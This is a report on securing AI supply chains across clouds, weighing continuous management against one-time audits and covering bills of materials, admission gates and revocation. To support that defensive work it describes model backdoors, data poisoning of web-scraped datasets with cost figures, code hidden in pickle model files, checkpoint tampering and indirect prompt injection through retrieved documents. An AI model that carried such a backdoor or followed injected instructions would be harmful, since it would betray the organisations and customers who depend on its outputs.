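# Securing the AI supply chain across hybrid and multi-cloud systems: continuous management and one-time audits

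## The AI supply chain and the two ways of checking it

The AI supply chain is everything an organisation must source or manage to build and run an AI system: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The term extends the older idea of a software supply chain, which consists of the libraries, tools and processes behind a program, most of them other people's work. An attacker who corrupts one popular library can reach every program that uses it. AI systems inherit this problem and add to it. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems that AI developers discuss online, notes that the older field deals mainly with source code, while AI also involves models, datasets and specialised development platforms.

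An organisation can check its AI supply chain by commissioning a one-time audit, which describes the system as it stood on certain dates, or by running a continuous programme that checks components as they arrive and change. Security firms and government agencies both recommend the continuous programme for AI. It costs money every year, and evidence is needed to show whether it catches enough problems that an audit would miss to justify that cost.

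### What the chain contains

The list of six components comes from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Its counterparts in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined it for the expanded version of March 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026, summary of changes).

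Developers use data to train a model, and often to supply documents for it to draw on after deployment. The trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. Pipelines, which the guidance covers under software, are the automated steps that build, test and release software or models, and they connect what developers approved to what runs. Engineers call them CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Hosting provides the machines, with their specialised processors, and the connection through which users reach the model. An artifact is any stored item that the chain produces or uses, such as a file of weights, a dataset, a software package, or a container image, which packs a program together with what it needs to run.

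Each component has its own risks. Data poisoning is tampering with training or reference data to change how a model behaves. A model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or its file may contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. For software, the guidance cites an AI library that installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines in 2024. Third-party services add dependence on the supplier's own suppliers and uncertainty about who must protect what.

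Organisations cannot protect components they do not know they have, so the agencies ask them to keep an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in a system, with their versions and origins. The agencies also ask each organisation to keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved.

### Why weights are harder to check than code

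*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides artifacts into symbolic and trained ones. Scripts, container images and prompt templates are symbolic. Someone wrote down their logic, so a reviewer can in principle read it and compare two versions line by line, although a typical open-source AI stack runs to hundreds of millions of lines. Weights are trained. Two versions of a model may differ in billions of numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal what the model will do. The eight agencies expect tools that explain a model's workings to help find tampering, though they describe that field as still evolving.

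Most checks on ordinary software use hashes, signatures or attestations. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if the file changes. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for the file. An attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what someone made an artifact, or of the state of the machine it runs on. All three also work on model files, but they prove less about weights because training is not exactly repeatable. An independent party can often rebuild a program from the same source in the same environment and get the same file bit for bit, so a different hash exposes tampering. In training, graphics processors finish their work in varying order, which affects rounding, and the small differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights even if nobody has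 tampered with either.

This is the verifiability gap, one of four that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. If an attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, the model still comes with a valid attestation. Retraining on clean machines and comparing hashes can't show whether the model was tampered with, because the hashes would differ even without an attack.

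Versioning fails when an operator cannot save a working combination of parts and return to it later. A company may tune its prompts, tests and filters around a model that another firm hosts. If the host replaces that model and withdraws the old one, the company can restore its own parts but not the model it tested them with.

The observability gap concerns faults that raise no alarm. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system that answers questions from a store of documents. Within two weeks, someone rebuilds the document index, tightens a filter and edits the model's instructions. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates stay normal. Unless the system recorded which versions produced each answer, staff may learn of the decline from complaints and have no good way to tell which change caused it.

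Traceability is the ability to list everything that went into an artifact and everything later made from it. Cesarano and Monperrus use the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand items of child sexual abuse material in it. Its report recommended withdrawing the models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically.

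Of the four gaps, verifiability seems the most specific to AI. Ordinary web services also change without notice, and large software projects also lose track of their dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus note that preparing the data and converting the finished model are often repeatable steps, which hashes can check in the usual way, so the verifiability gap is only partial. They argue for all four gaps from how the tools work and give illustrations, but they do not show how often each gap leads to harm.

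### Hosting on several clouds

A cloud is a pool of computers that customers rent over a network. A customer requests a server through a web page or a line of code, gets it in minutes and gives it back when the work is done. A public cloud serves many customers, while a private cloud serves a single organisation, often from its own data centre. *Account for Complexities Introduced by Hybrid Cloud and Multi-Cloud Environments* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency (NSA), uses "hybrid" for a combination of private and public cloud and "multi-cloud" for the use of several providers. Organisations combine clouds to avoid dependence on one provider and to use the particular strengths of each.

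An insurer's staff might use an AI assistant to settle claims. The insurer might keep customers' files on its own servers, rent graphics processors from one cloud to adapt a model it downloaded, and send the hardest questions to a model on a second cloud. The assistant would then be both hybrid and multi-cloud, though it would look like a single program to the staff.

Several parties now share responsibility for its security. A customer who rents a bare machine must patch nearly all the software on it, while one who rents a finished application controls little beyond accounts, settings and data. GSA's *Cloud Basics*, an introduction from the US government's purchasing agency, likewise says that the division of duties depends on the kind of service bought. Our insurer therefore has a different division for each place its assistant runs, and if two parties each assign a duty to the other, nobody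 performs it.

Logs, the records of who did what and when, are split in a similar way. In *Multi-Cloud Architecture Challenges*, a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Iorga, Goren and colleagues (2026) describe providers that differ in how they format logs, how long they keep them and what they let customers export. To follow an intruder from the rented processors to the customer files, the insurer's investigators would have to combine logs that weren't designed to fit together.

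Using several clouds also multiplies credentials. Each provider has its own permission system, and its tools for storing passwords and keys work best inside its own boundary, so organisations end up with copies of the same secret in several places. This complicates revocation, which means making a leaked or distrusted key, token or artifact unusable everywhere that accepted it. One forgotten copy is enough to let an attacker back in. A workload identity reduces the problem by giving a running program a short-lived, verifiable identity in place of a stored password or key. An AI gateway, which is software that routes requests to many model providers, can concentrate the risk in one place because it holds credentials for all of them. Early in 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

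NSA warns that having a separate team manage each cloud can leave differences in configuration that attackers can exploit. Iorga and colleagues also report that teams are split this way, and attribute it to a shortage of staff who know more than one provider well. Their findings come from problems that members of an open working group submitted and discussed at monthly meetings, so they are a fair guide to what practitioners find difficult but don't show how many breaches result.

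### Assessment and programme compared

Point-in-time assessment covers audits, reviews and penetration tests (attacks that the owner has authorised). NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides an assessment into planning, execution and a final phase in which assessors look for root causes, recommend remedies and write the report. Assessors test systems, examine documents and settings, and interview people. According to the guide, testing often has a narrow scope because time is short, while real attackers can take as long as they like, and assessments are not meant to replace the ongoing upkeep of security.

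A continuous programme is a standing process that keeps an inventory, checks each change before use, monitors what runs, re-tests on set triggers and withdraws what fails. Much of the checking happens at an admission gate, a check that an artifact must pass before entering or running in the organisation's systems. The gate may impose a quarantine period, a fixed wait between the publication of a new version and its first use, which gives others time to discover whether the version is malicious. The programme's aim is to shorten the exposure window, the time during which a harmful change is present and not yet contained. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues for a similar measure, the time from the onset of an incident to its effective containment.

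| | Point-in-time assessment | Continuous programme |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Selected systems, settings and documents, as they stood on the dates of the work | Components in the inventory, incoming changes and running systems |
| When | Over days or weeks, then perhaps not again for a year | At each change, at set intervals and after set events |
| Who does it | Assessors, often from outside the organisation | The organisation's own staff and tools, under a named owner |
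| What triggers it | A contract, a legal duty, a purchase or the calendar | A new version, a newly discovered flaw, an alert or an incident |
| What it produces | A report with findings, causes and recommendations | A current inventory, approvals and refusals, alerts and withdrawals |
| How it fails | The system changes after the report, or time runs out before assessors reach the weak spot | Nobody acts on the alerts, the tools miss what they do not look for, or staff go easy on their own work |

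Continuous management and one-time audits both have to rely on a supplier's assurances if the supplier does not allow inspection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that organisations that deploy other firms' AI systems cannot reliably assess those firms' security.

### What "continuous" can mean

People use the word for at least three things, and an organisation can have one of them without the others.

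In its narrowest sense, "continuous" means frequent scanning, with a tool looking for known flaws every night or every few minutes. Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011), in *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, acknowledge in a footnote that data collection always happens at discrete intervals, and use "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk. On this view, nightly scanning is a series of small, frequent assessments, each of which misses whatever the scanner does not test.

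A check at every change happens when something new arrives, not on a schedule. Each new model, package or dataset has to pass the admission gate. This can stop a bad version before it runs, which a scan of running systems cannot do. But some changes do not pass through the gate. A provider may alter a model behind the same web address, or a researcher may find a serious flaw in a package that the organisation admitted last year.

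In the fullest sense of "continuous", management is standing work that somebody owns, with a budget and the authority to take a system out of use. Dempsey and colleagues describe a cycle in which an organisation sets a strategy, establishes a programme, puts it into operation, analyses the results, responds to them and revises the strategy. Most of that cycle is deciding and responding, which software does not do unaided. They also say that neither manual nor automated work alone can monitor a whole organisation efficiently.

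Under continuous management, different checks can run at different intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, bases how often something is checked on how fast it changes. It proposes a deep review of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review after events such as a training run or a release, and constant automated monitoring of configurations and the behaviour of hosted models. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly separates calendar reviews, monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessment after an event. It presents the benefit of its monitoring scheme as a hypothesis and its suggested intervals as illustrative.

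*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for stationing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but acknowledges that the cost may be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews give comparable assurance. The paper describes such cases as likely to be uncommon, but it is about the fastest-moving AI companies. The insurer with one assistant and two model updates a year might well be such a case. The paper also warns that working closely with a company for a long time can weaken an evaluator's independence, which is less of a problem for an auditor who visits and leaves.

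### The claim and who makes it

Atos' *Securing AI workloads across the hybrid and multi cloud AI supply chain*, a 2026 article in the French technology company's security magazine, argues that this work "is not a one-time technical exercise but a continuous management process". The article sets out four phases. An organisation first decides which uses of AI it allows and who approves them, then adopts NIST's framework for managing AI risk, builds security checks into its software pipelines, and tightens control over the identities of people and programs. Atos' *Rethinking the AI supply chain security*, in the same issue, explains that the process needs to be continuous because the models, data, tools and services that make up AI systems keep changing after deployment.

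Atos has a commercial interest in this claim. A cybersecurity director for strategic deals and a business development manager wrote the article, which closes by inviting readers to get in touch for an "unbiased assessment". According to Atos (2026), its security services include both auditing and managed services, so it can earn money from either way of checking. This doesn't make the claim false, and the eight national agencies, which have no such services to market, also ask for "initial and ongoing assessments". However, their guidance is advice and does not measure how much safer an organisation becomes by following it.

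The claim also has two parts. The first is that an assessment of an AI supply chain soon goes out of date, and the second is that a continuous programme would catch what the assessment misses, at a cost the organisation can afford. Evidence that models and packages change every week supports only the first, because a programme can monitor every change and still fail to recognise the harmful one.

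## What a continuous programme does with models, data and pipelines

A continuous programme runs the same cycle of inventory, admission, monitoring, re-assessment and revocation for every part of an AI system, and each step produces a record that later steps depend on.

Published guidance covers these steps unevenly, so an organisation has to draw on several documents. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a catalogue of threats and countermeasures, is the most detailed overall. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, and covers data, applications and infrastructure separately for organisations that train models and for those that build on other people's. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, covers data in more depth. The eight-agency guidance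 led by the Australian Signals Directorate is broader and shorter.

These documents record what experts agree on. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) describes its list of minimum contents for an AIBOM, published in May, as the product of "expert consensus". Some of the agencies involved investigate attacks themselves, which gives their advice some weight. But none of the documents compares organisations that follow the advice with those that don't, so they do not show that the measures reduce harm.

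### The operating cycle

| Step | Input | Decision | Who decides | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purchase records, pipeline output, scans of running machines | Whether the item belongs there, and who owns it | Owner of each AI system | AIBOM entry with version, origin, hash and owner |
| Admission | A new model, dataset, package or container image | Admit, refuse, or admit for limited uses | Security engineer together with the system's owner | Test results, approved hash, names of approvers |
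| Monitoring | Logs, inputs and outputs, published warnings | Close, investigate or escalate | Security operations staff | The alert and the reason for closing it |
| Re-assessment | A trigger event, or a date | Keep, restrict or withdraw | Model owner, advised by a tester who did not build the system | New results beside the old ones |
| Revocation and recovery | A failed test, a confirmed attack or a supplier's warning | What to block and what to run instead | Incident lead with authority to stop a service | Time of each action, places searched, version restored |

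The job titles are examples. The Coalition for Secure AI advises executives to set up a governance group with security, legal, technical and business members, but leaves the individual decisions to each organisation. The last row is the most important to settle in advance, because taking a claims assistant offline costs an insurer money, and an analyst who spots a problem overnight may wait for permission if nobody has said who can give it.

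The steps also use one another's results. Admission adds an entry to the inventory, and the inventory shows which systems a new warning concerns. After a withdrawal, a new rule at the admission gate stops anyone from downloading the same bad file again.

When an organisation can't inspect a component, it has to rely on the supplier for much of the information about it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend contracts that set security requirements, grant audit rights and restrict how the supplier may use the customer's data. They also want suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) borrows the phrase "Know Your Supplier" for this kind of checking.

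### Models

The registry of approved models works best if it identifies each model by its hash, because a file can change while its name and version number stay the same. Each entry can also record the model's origin, file format, licence, test results, permitted uses and approvers. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a strict policy against deploying any model without proper records of its origin.

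A model's file format determines whether loading the model can run an attacker's code. Python's pickle format, long common for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a computer executes them when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions to the file. Formats such as safetensors store the model's numerical weights and a description of their layout, with nothing to execute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using non-executable formats, or settings that load only weights, and report that these rarely have significant downsides.

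A format rule has to cover the whole package, because attackers can also put code in an installation or preprocessing script that comes with the model. Even then, the rule does not stop malware that is hidden in pieces among the weights and reassembled by another program, or a backdoor in the model's behaviour, which needs no executable code.

The organisation verifies a file when it retrieves it and again when a machine loads it. A matching hash at retrieval shows that the download is the file its publisher released. The check at loading guards against changes made in between, for instance by an employee with access to storage. Such changes can also happen during training, which can take weeks and saves its progress in files called checkpoints. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a malicious insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force a restart, so that training resumes from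 the tampered copy. It therefore recommends signing checkpoints and verifying them before each use.

Behavioural tests show how a model acts, which a hash can't. The insurer from the earlier example might collect 500 old claims with known correct outcomes, add some attempts to extract customer data, and run them all several times when it approves a model. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so repeating the tests shows how much variation is normal. These results become the baseline, and a later result outside the normal range is a reason to investigate.

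Anyone who can change the baseline can hide a change in the model, so the reference data need protection too. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that fraudulent test results could get a malicious model promoted, and recommends tamper-proof records of the test method and its outcome. The larger weakness is that a model with a backdoor passes the test unless the 500 claims include its trigger.

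Monitoring can catch some things that the tests miss. One technique in the catalogue is to record which functions of the underlying software a model's program calls during training and testing. If the program starts opening files or network connections in production, the departure from that record triggers an alert.

The joint guidance calls for tests throughout a model's life, because both the model and the methods of testing it can change. In practice, that means repeating the baseline tests after events such as these:

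- New weights, even if the supplier describes the release as minor.
- A new or changed adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that alters how a larger model behaves.
- An edited prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.
- An update to the serving software, which loads the model and passes requests to it. An update can change numerical precision or default settings, and with them the answers.
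- A newly published attack. Here the model is the same as before, but the old tests did not look for the problem.

Hosted models complicate this because the customer may never see the event. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that providers may alter their serving infrastructure without notice and change a model's behaviour in ways that customers cannot detect. For a hosted model, the insurer could run a short version of its baseline every day. This would reveal a large change in behaviour, though not its cause.

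### Data

Sherman matches the data in an AI supply chain to established security controls and finds that access limits, continuous monitoring and encryption already deal with many of the risks. The main exceptions he identifies are data poisoning and backdoors. For example, an organisation that encrypts the text it collects from the web may still train on a page that an attacker wrote to poison the model.

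Outside data therefore need a separate stage before admission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storing the data on dedicated, isolated systems and scanning them for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Staff should move the data to internal systems only after the data pass these scans. This isolation is separate from the quarantine period, which is a delay. NSA adds that the organisation should sign each dataset on intake so that it can detect any later changes.

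Some large datasets, such as COYO-700M, link to images on other people's websites. When a website's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different images there. NSA reports that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. If the curators publish a hash for each image, users can discard every download that doesn't match.

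A hash check does not detect material that was already bad when the hash was computed. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to correct them. An analysis cited by the NSA estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Users of the dataset can do little about this except choose snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

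Once data has entered the system, NSA recommends keeping it in an append-only database, where each revision is added as a new entry signed by the person who made it. Before a training run, the pipeline checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run stops and staff audit the whole database. NSA concedes that a strictly append-only database isn't always practical, because organisations may sometimes need to delete old material.

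Each training run then uses a numbered snapshot and produces a manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the manifest to give each source's version, origin and hashes, describe its contents and record how it was processed. The manifest should also record the proportion of training examples drawn from each source. A developer might take 80% of the examples from high-confidence sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. An insider who swapped the 80% and 5% figures would change the model without altering any data file.

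A snapshot preserves any poisoned data it contains, but if researchers later report a problem with one source, it lets the organisation list the models that used that source. Nobody could do this tracing automatically for LAION-5B.

Document collections that a live system searches need different treatment from training data. The insurer's assistant might look up policy wordings and repair estimates before it answers. A poisoned document can affect the next answer, while a poisoned training example has no effect until the next training run. The document can also contain hidden instructions that the model follows as though they came from the user, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Staff add hundreds of documents a day, so running full tests after each one would be impractical.

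Instead, the insurer can limit who may add documents, check each one on entry and keep old versions of the index. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends filters that look for injected instructions, access controls on the database and strict separation between collections, so one customer's documents don't turn up in answers to another. The coalition also counts the embedding model as part of the supply chain. This second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers so the system can find passages with similar meanings. If someone tampers with it, the assistant retrieves the wrong documents even though every document is sound.

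If the system stores which passages it used for each answer, staff can trace a bad answer to its source document and remove that document. Asking the system a few dozen fixed questions after each index rebuild would catch gross errors the same day.

Monitoring has to separate attacks from drift, a change in real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate. NSA suggests that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This rule is rough, because a patient attacker could poison a dataset slowly, and one of NSA's own examples of drift, a supplier switching a data field from miles to kilometres, would look abrupt. The speed of a change is still a fair guide to how urgently someone should investigate it.

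### Pipelines

Pipelines turn decisions about models and data into running software, so anyone who controls a pipeline can bypass those decisions. Developers often specify "version 2 or later" of a package, so each build fetches the publisher's latest release. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning every dependency to an exact version with a verified hash and scanning it before it reaches the training machines.

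Fixed versions also stop security patches from being installed automatically. The catalogue calls for regular updates too, and an organisation can keep versions fixed and still update them by submitting each update as a proposed change that goes through the admission gate. Urgent patches need a faster route with a named approver, because a quarantine period that keeps out malicious releases also delays patches.

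In an isolated build, each job starts on a fresh machine that can reach only the approved stores of code and data, and the pipeline destroys the machine afterwards. This makes it hard for malware in one build to spread to the next. Isolation also stops developers from bringing unreviewed changes from their own computers into a production training run, a problem the catalogue describes.

Narrow credentials limit what a compromised job can do. A job that tests an outside package needs to read the source code, but it doesn't need the keys to the customer database or permission to publish a release. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends giving each component the minimum access it needs, granting extra access only for as long as a task needs it, and auditing these permissions regularly.

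The same catalogue prescribes two-person review as a defence against insiders who plant a backdoor in a model's source code. Organisations can apply the rule to releases too, so that nobody can put their own change into production alone. The second reviewer can't read a change to weights line by line, and has to check their origin, hashes and test results instead. The second approval adds no protection if one administrator can approve from both accounts.

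An intruder with administrator rights might switch these protections off. The programme should therefore send an alert whenever somebody unpins a version, adds a credential, edits the list of approvers, opens a build machine to the internet or turns off a log. The alert has to go to people outside the team that runs the pipeline, and the intruder must not be able to delete it.

### How an AIBOM helps after a warning

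The AIBOM grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a similar list for ordinary programs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cyber security agency CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data because AI is software. The G7 countries' agencies set out a common vision for AIBOMs in 2025 and specified their minimum contents in 2026.

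The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts the contents of a software bill of materials for AI into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance indicators. The entry for a model includes its version, producer, hash, licence, training method and the earlier models it came from. None of this is mandatory. The working group considered adding how autonomously a system acts, which would help judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently.

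A pipeline can produce most of an AIBOM. During a build, a tool reads the package lists, computes a hash for each file and copies data origins from the training manifest. People add what the tool can't find, such as the intended use. The pipeline then dates and signs the document and stores it with the release. It has to repeat these steps at every release, or the AIBOM will only describe the system as it was at an earlier one.

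The stage at which the tool runs affects what it finds. A list made from source code shows the components the developers requested, which can differ from those found by scanning the finished container. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with international partner agencies, added the stage, which it calls "generation context", and a hash for each component to the expected fields.

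Suppose a warning names a model or a package version. Answering "where do we run this?" takes several searches:

1. Staff search all AIBOMs for the name, the identifier and the hash. The search has to include components inside other components.
2. They follow the lineage fields to models derived from the one in the warning. A fine-tuned or converted copy has a different hash, so a search for the original hash misses it.
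3. They look up where each affected system runs. The G7's minimum contents describe a system but have no field for every running copy, so this information must come from deployment records.
4. They scan running machines for copies that nobody listed.

The G7 group tells authors to mark an entry "unknown" when they have no access to a model's file, as with most models that another company hosts. A hash search won't find those models, so staff have to ask the supplier.

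ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cyber security agency, says that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) will shorten response times to vulnerabilities and breaches, but gives no measurements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group is more careful and stresses that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and that organisations must connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. CISA considers that modern organisations have too much software to assess by hand, which is why both documents insist on machine-readable formats. Even a complete and searchable AIBOM only helps after someone has found the problem and published a warning.

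### A prototype and its tests

In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to generate AIBOMs automatically. They designed it for trusted research environments, secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data such as medical records.

The AIBOM extends CycloneDX, an existing SBOM format, with fields for the model's hash, the source of its training data, the settings it ran with, the container image and the hash of the results. Five small programs fill in the record. One lists the installed packages before the job starts, one tracks what the job loads while it runs, and one records the model's structure and settings. Another checks each package against public vulnerability databases, and the last ties the results to the AIBOM so that nobody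 can later swap them unnoticed.

The main test used a model that predicts cancer outcomes in a simulated research environment. Radanliev and colleagues also checked the format on 25 AIBOM files, and their tool detected every structural or content error. Across 17 data science workflows with 6,520 software components, the system matched 181 distinct vulnerabilities and raised 51 critical alerts. Analysts' average time per round of validation fell from 110 minutes to 41.

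In a controlled comparison with two established scanners, 96.2% of the system's vulnerability matches were correct, and it found 91.4% of the known vulnerabilities it should have found. It missed the rest, about one in twelve, mainly because some packages did not appear in any list or because version information in older containers was ambiguous. The article does not explain how the researchers established the correct answers. If they relied on the two scanners, a vulnerability that both overlooked would not count as a miss.

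Another test was to rebuild the same software at four sites using only the AIBOM. Overall fidelity was 98.7%, and three of the four sites obtained containers that matched bit for bit. The differences arose where a site's security rules blocked the system from looking up hashes on an outside server. Organisations with strict network rules would need their own copy of that service.

The prototype shows that software can produce AIBOMs quickly. In a load test, it checked the format of a typical file in 47 milliseconds and looked up vulnerabilities for about 300 components in an average of 2.3 seconds. But the cancer model was built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is far simpler than a large language model. Radanliev and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis on other types of model, including deep-learning frameworks, but don't report results for each type separately.

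None of the tests involved a poisoned dataset, a backdoored model or an attacker trying to falsify the AIBOM, and the researchers did not measure how quickly an organisation could withdraw a bad component. They leave studies of everyday use in independent organisations to future work, saying that legal and contractual limits make controlled comparisons there difficult. The saving in analyst time is therefore the closest the article comes to showing a practical benefit.

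### One model version from download to withdrawal

The insurer's use of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, shows how the steps fit together. The time limits here are examples, and a hospital or small software company might choose very different ones.

When the model's developer publishes version 3.1, the insurer's gate quarantines it for seven days. An engineer then has one working day to download that exact version to an isolated store. The pipeline compares the model's hash with the published one, verifies the signature if there is one, rejects executable formats and scans the accompanying scripts.

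Testing takes up to five working days. The engineers first run the baseline claims on the downloaded model. They then train an adapter on a numbered snapshot of the insurer's data and convert the result to a more compact format that runs on cheaper processors. Each resulting artifact gets its own hash and an AIBOM entry that identifies its parent. The engineers have to repeat the tests on the final, converted model because that version will process customers' claims.

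Two people have two working days to approve or refuse the release, and an approval expires after six months. The serving software verifies the hash as it loads the model. For three days the new version handles 5% of claims while staff compare its answers with those of version 3.0, and then it takes over. The checks have by then delayed any improvements or repairs in 3.1 by about three weeks from publication.

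Three months later, researchers report that a certain phrase makes version 3.1 ignore its instructions. The insurer allows four hours to read the warning and judge whether it applies, and another hour to search the AIBOMs. The search finds the approved model, its adapted and converted descendants, and a forgotten test copy on the rented processors. A scan of running machines finds another copy that a data scientist had made for an experiment.

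Blocking the hashes at the gate takes minutes and prevents new copies from starting. Copies already in memory keep running, so staff have to stop each one within 24 hours. They also revoke any credentials the model's programs could use, in case somebody has already exploited the flaw.

To recover, the insurer goes back to version 3.0, together with the adapter, prompt and serving software it tested with that version. The old weights might behave unpredictably with newer parts. Before the switch, an engineer tries the reported phrase on 3.0, since that version may have the same flaw. If 3.0 fails too, employees settle claims by hand until the insurer finds a replacement.

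Over the next five working days, staff search three months of logs for the phrase and review any claims in which it appeared. They keep one isolated copy of the withdrawn model as evidence. They also add the phrase to the baseline tests, which every future version has to pass.

### Measuring whether the programme works

The guides give much more detail on what to do than on how to tell whether it is working. An organisation could start with five measures.

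Inventory coverage is the share of running artifacts that have a matching entry in the inventory. The count of running artifacts has to come from an independent scan, because checking the inventory against itself would always show full coverage. If a scan finds 400 artifacts and 372 match, coverage is 93%, and the other 28 need investigation.

The share of running artifacts that passed the admission gate can be lower than the share that are listed, because someone may list a model without testing it. Counting emergency exceptions separately is useful because if a third of releases use the emergency route, the normal route is probably too slow and staff have learned to avoid it.

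The time from warning to revocation should be measured from when the warning becomes public until the last copy stops, because an average hides the slowest cases. If an organisation stops 19 of 20 copies within six hours but takes nine days to find the last one, the median is no more than six hours, even though the exposure window was nine days.

The "re-tests on time" measure is the share of trigger events that led to a completed re-test within the time limit. The measure depends on staff noticing those events, so they should check their list of events against the pipeline's change log and, for hosted models, the suppliers' release notes.

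The first four measures can all look good even while the gate lets harmful files through. To test the gate, a team can submit harmless imitations of attacks without telling its operators, such as a model with altered weights, a package with the wrong hash, or a document containing a hidden instruction. The team then reports the share of imitations that the programme stops alongside the share of legitimate submissions that it wrongly refuses, because a gate that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first figure. Outside testers should design some of the imitations, since the programme's own staff tend to imitate attacks they know how to catch.

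## Running the programme across several clouds and an organisation's own hardware

An admission gate can block only what passes through it, and an assistant that runs in two clouds and a data centre has at least three entry points. The insurer therefore needs a gate, a log store and a means of revocation in each place. Each provider built its own tools for these jobs, so the insurer can't copy one set-up to all three.

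Permissions, for example, work differently in each environment. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, an organisation-wide policy can limit what each account may do, but it doesn't grant any permissions. On Google Cloud, a permission granted on a folder applies to every project in that folder, and blocking it in one project requires a separate deny rule. An engineer who knows only AWS might add a narrow permission to one Google Cloud project and overlook a broad one that the project inherits. In the organisation's own data centre, access may depend on accounts on each server, which don't correspond to either cloud's permissions.

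Key stores also differ between clouds, and cloud key services generally don't let customers export encryption keys created in them. If cloud A encrypts a model file under such a key, the insurer must either decrypt the file and encrypt it again for cloud B, or let programs in cloud B call cloud A's key service. Decrypting the file leaves an unprotected copy somewhere for a time. Calling cloud A's key service requires another credential, and programs in cloud B can't decrypt the file when cloud A is down.

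### Who secures what

A commercial model API gives customers access to a model that runs on the provider's systems. A managed model service offers a catalogue of models in a customer's cloud account, often with tools for fine-tuning them. Customers who rent graphics processors (GPUs) install and run the model themselves.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out duties for finished applications, managed platforms and rented infrastructure. Oracle A-Team's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog post from the cloud provider Oracle, deals with customers who bring their own model to rented machines. It makes them responsible for the weights, the program that exposes the model to users, and the model's integrity at deployment. On owned hardware, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the organisation is responsible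 for everything. Applied to the insurer's choices, these documents lead to roughly the following division:

| Task | Commercial model API | Managed model service | Rented GPUs | Owned machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Insurer |
| Operating system and serving software | Provider | Provider | Insurer, above the layer that separates customers | Insurer |
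| Origin and integrity of the weights | Provider | Provider for the catalogue, insurer for its choice of model and its training data | Insurer | Insurer |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Provider for basic filters, insurer for its own rules | Provider for basic filters, insurer for its own rules | Insurer | Insurer |
| Application, prompts and connected data | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
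| Users, keys and permissions | Insurer, with the provider's tools | Insurer, with the provider's tools | Insurer, with the provider's tools | Insurer |
| Logs | Provider records them, insurer collects what it can export | Provider supplies the function, insurer turns it on | Provider for the hardware, insurer for the rest | Insurer |

CoSAI says every activity should have exactly one accountable party, but its own summary matrix marks all five layers of an AI system on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The insurer therefore has to split each shared task until every piece has one owner. For example, it might split "logs" into turning on logging, exporting the records every night and checking that they arrived.

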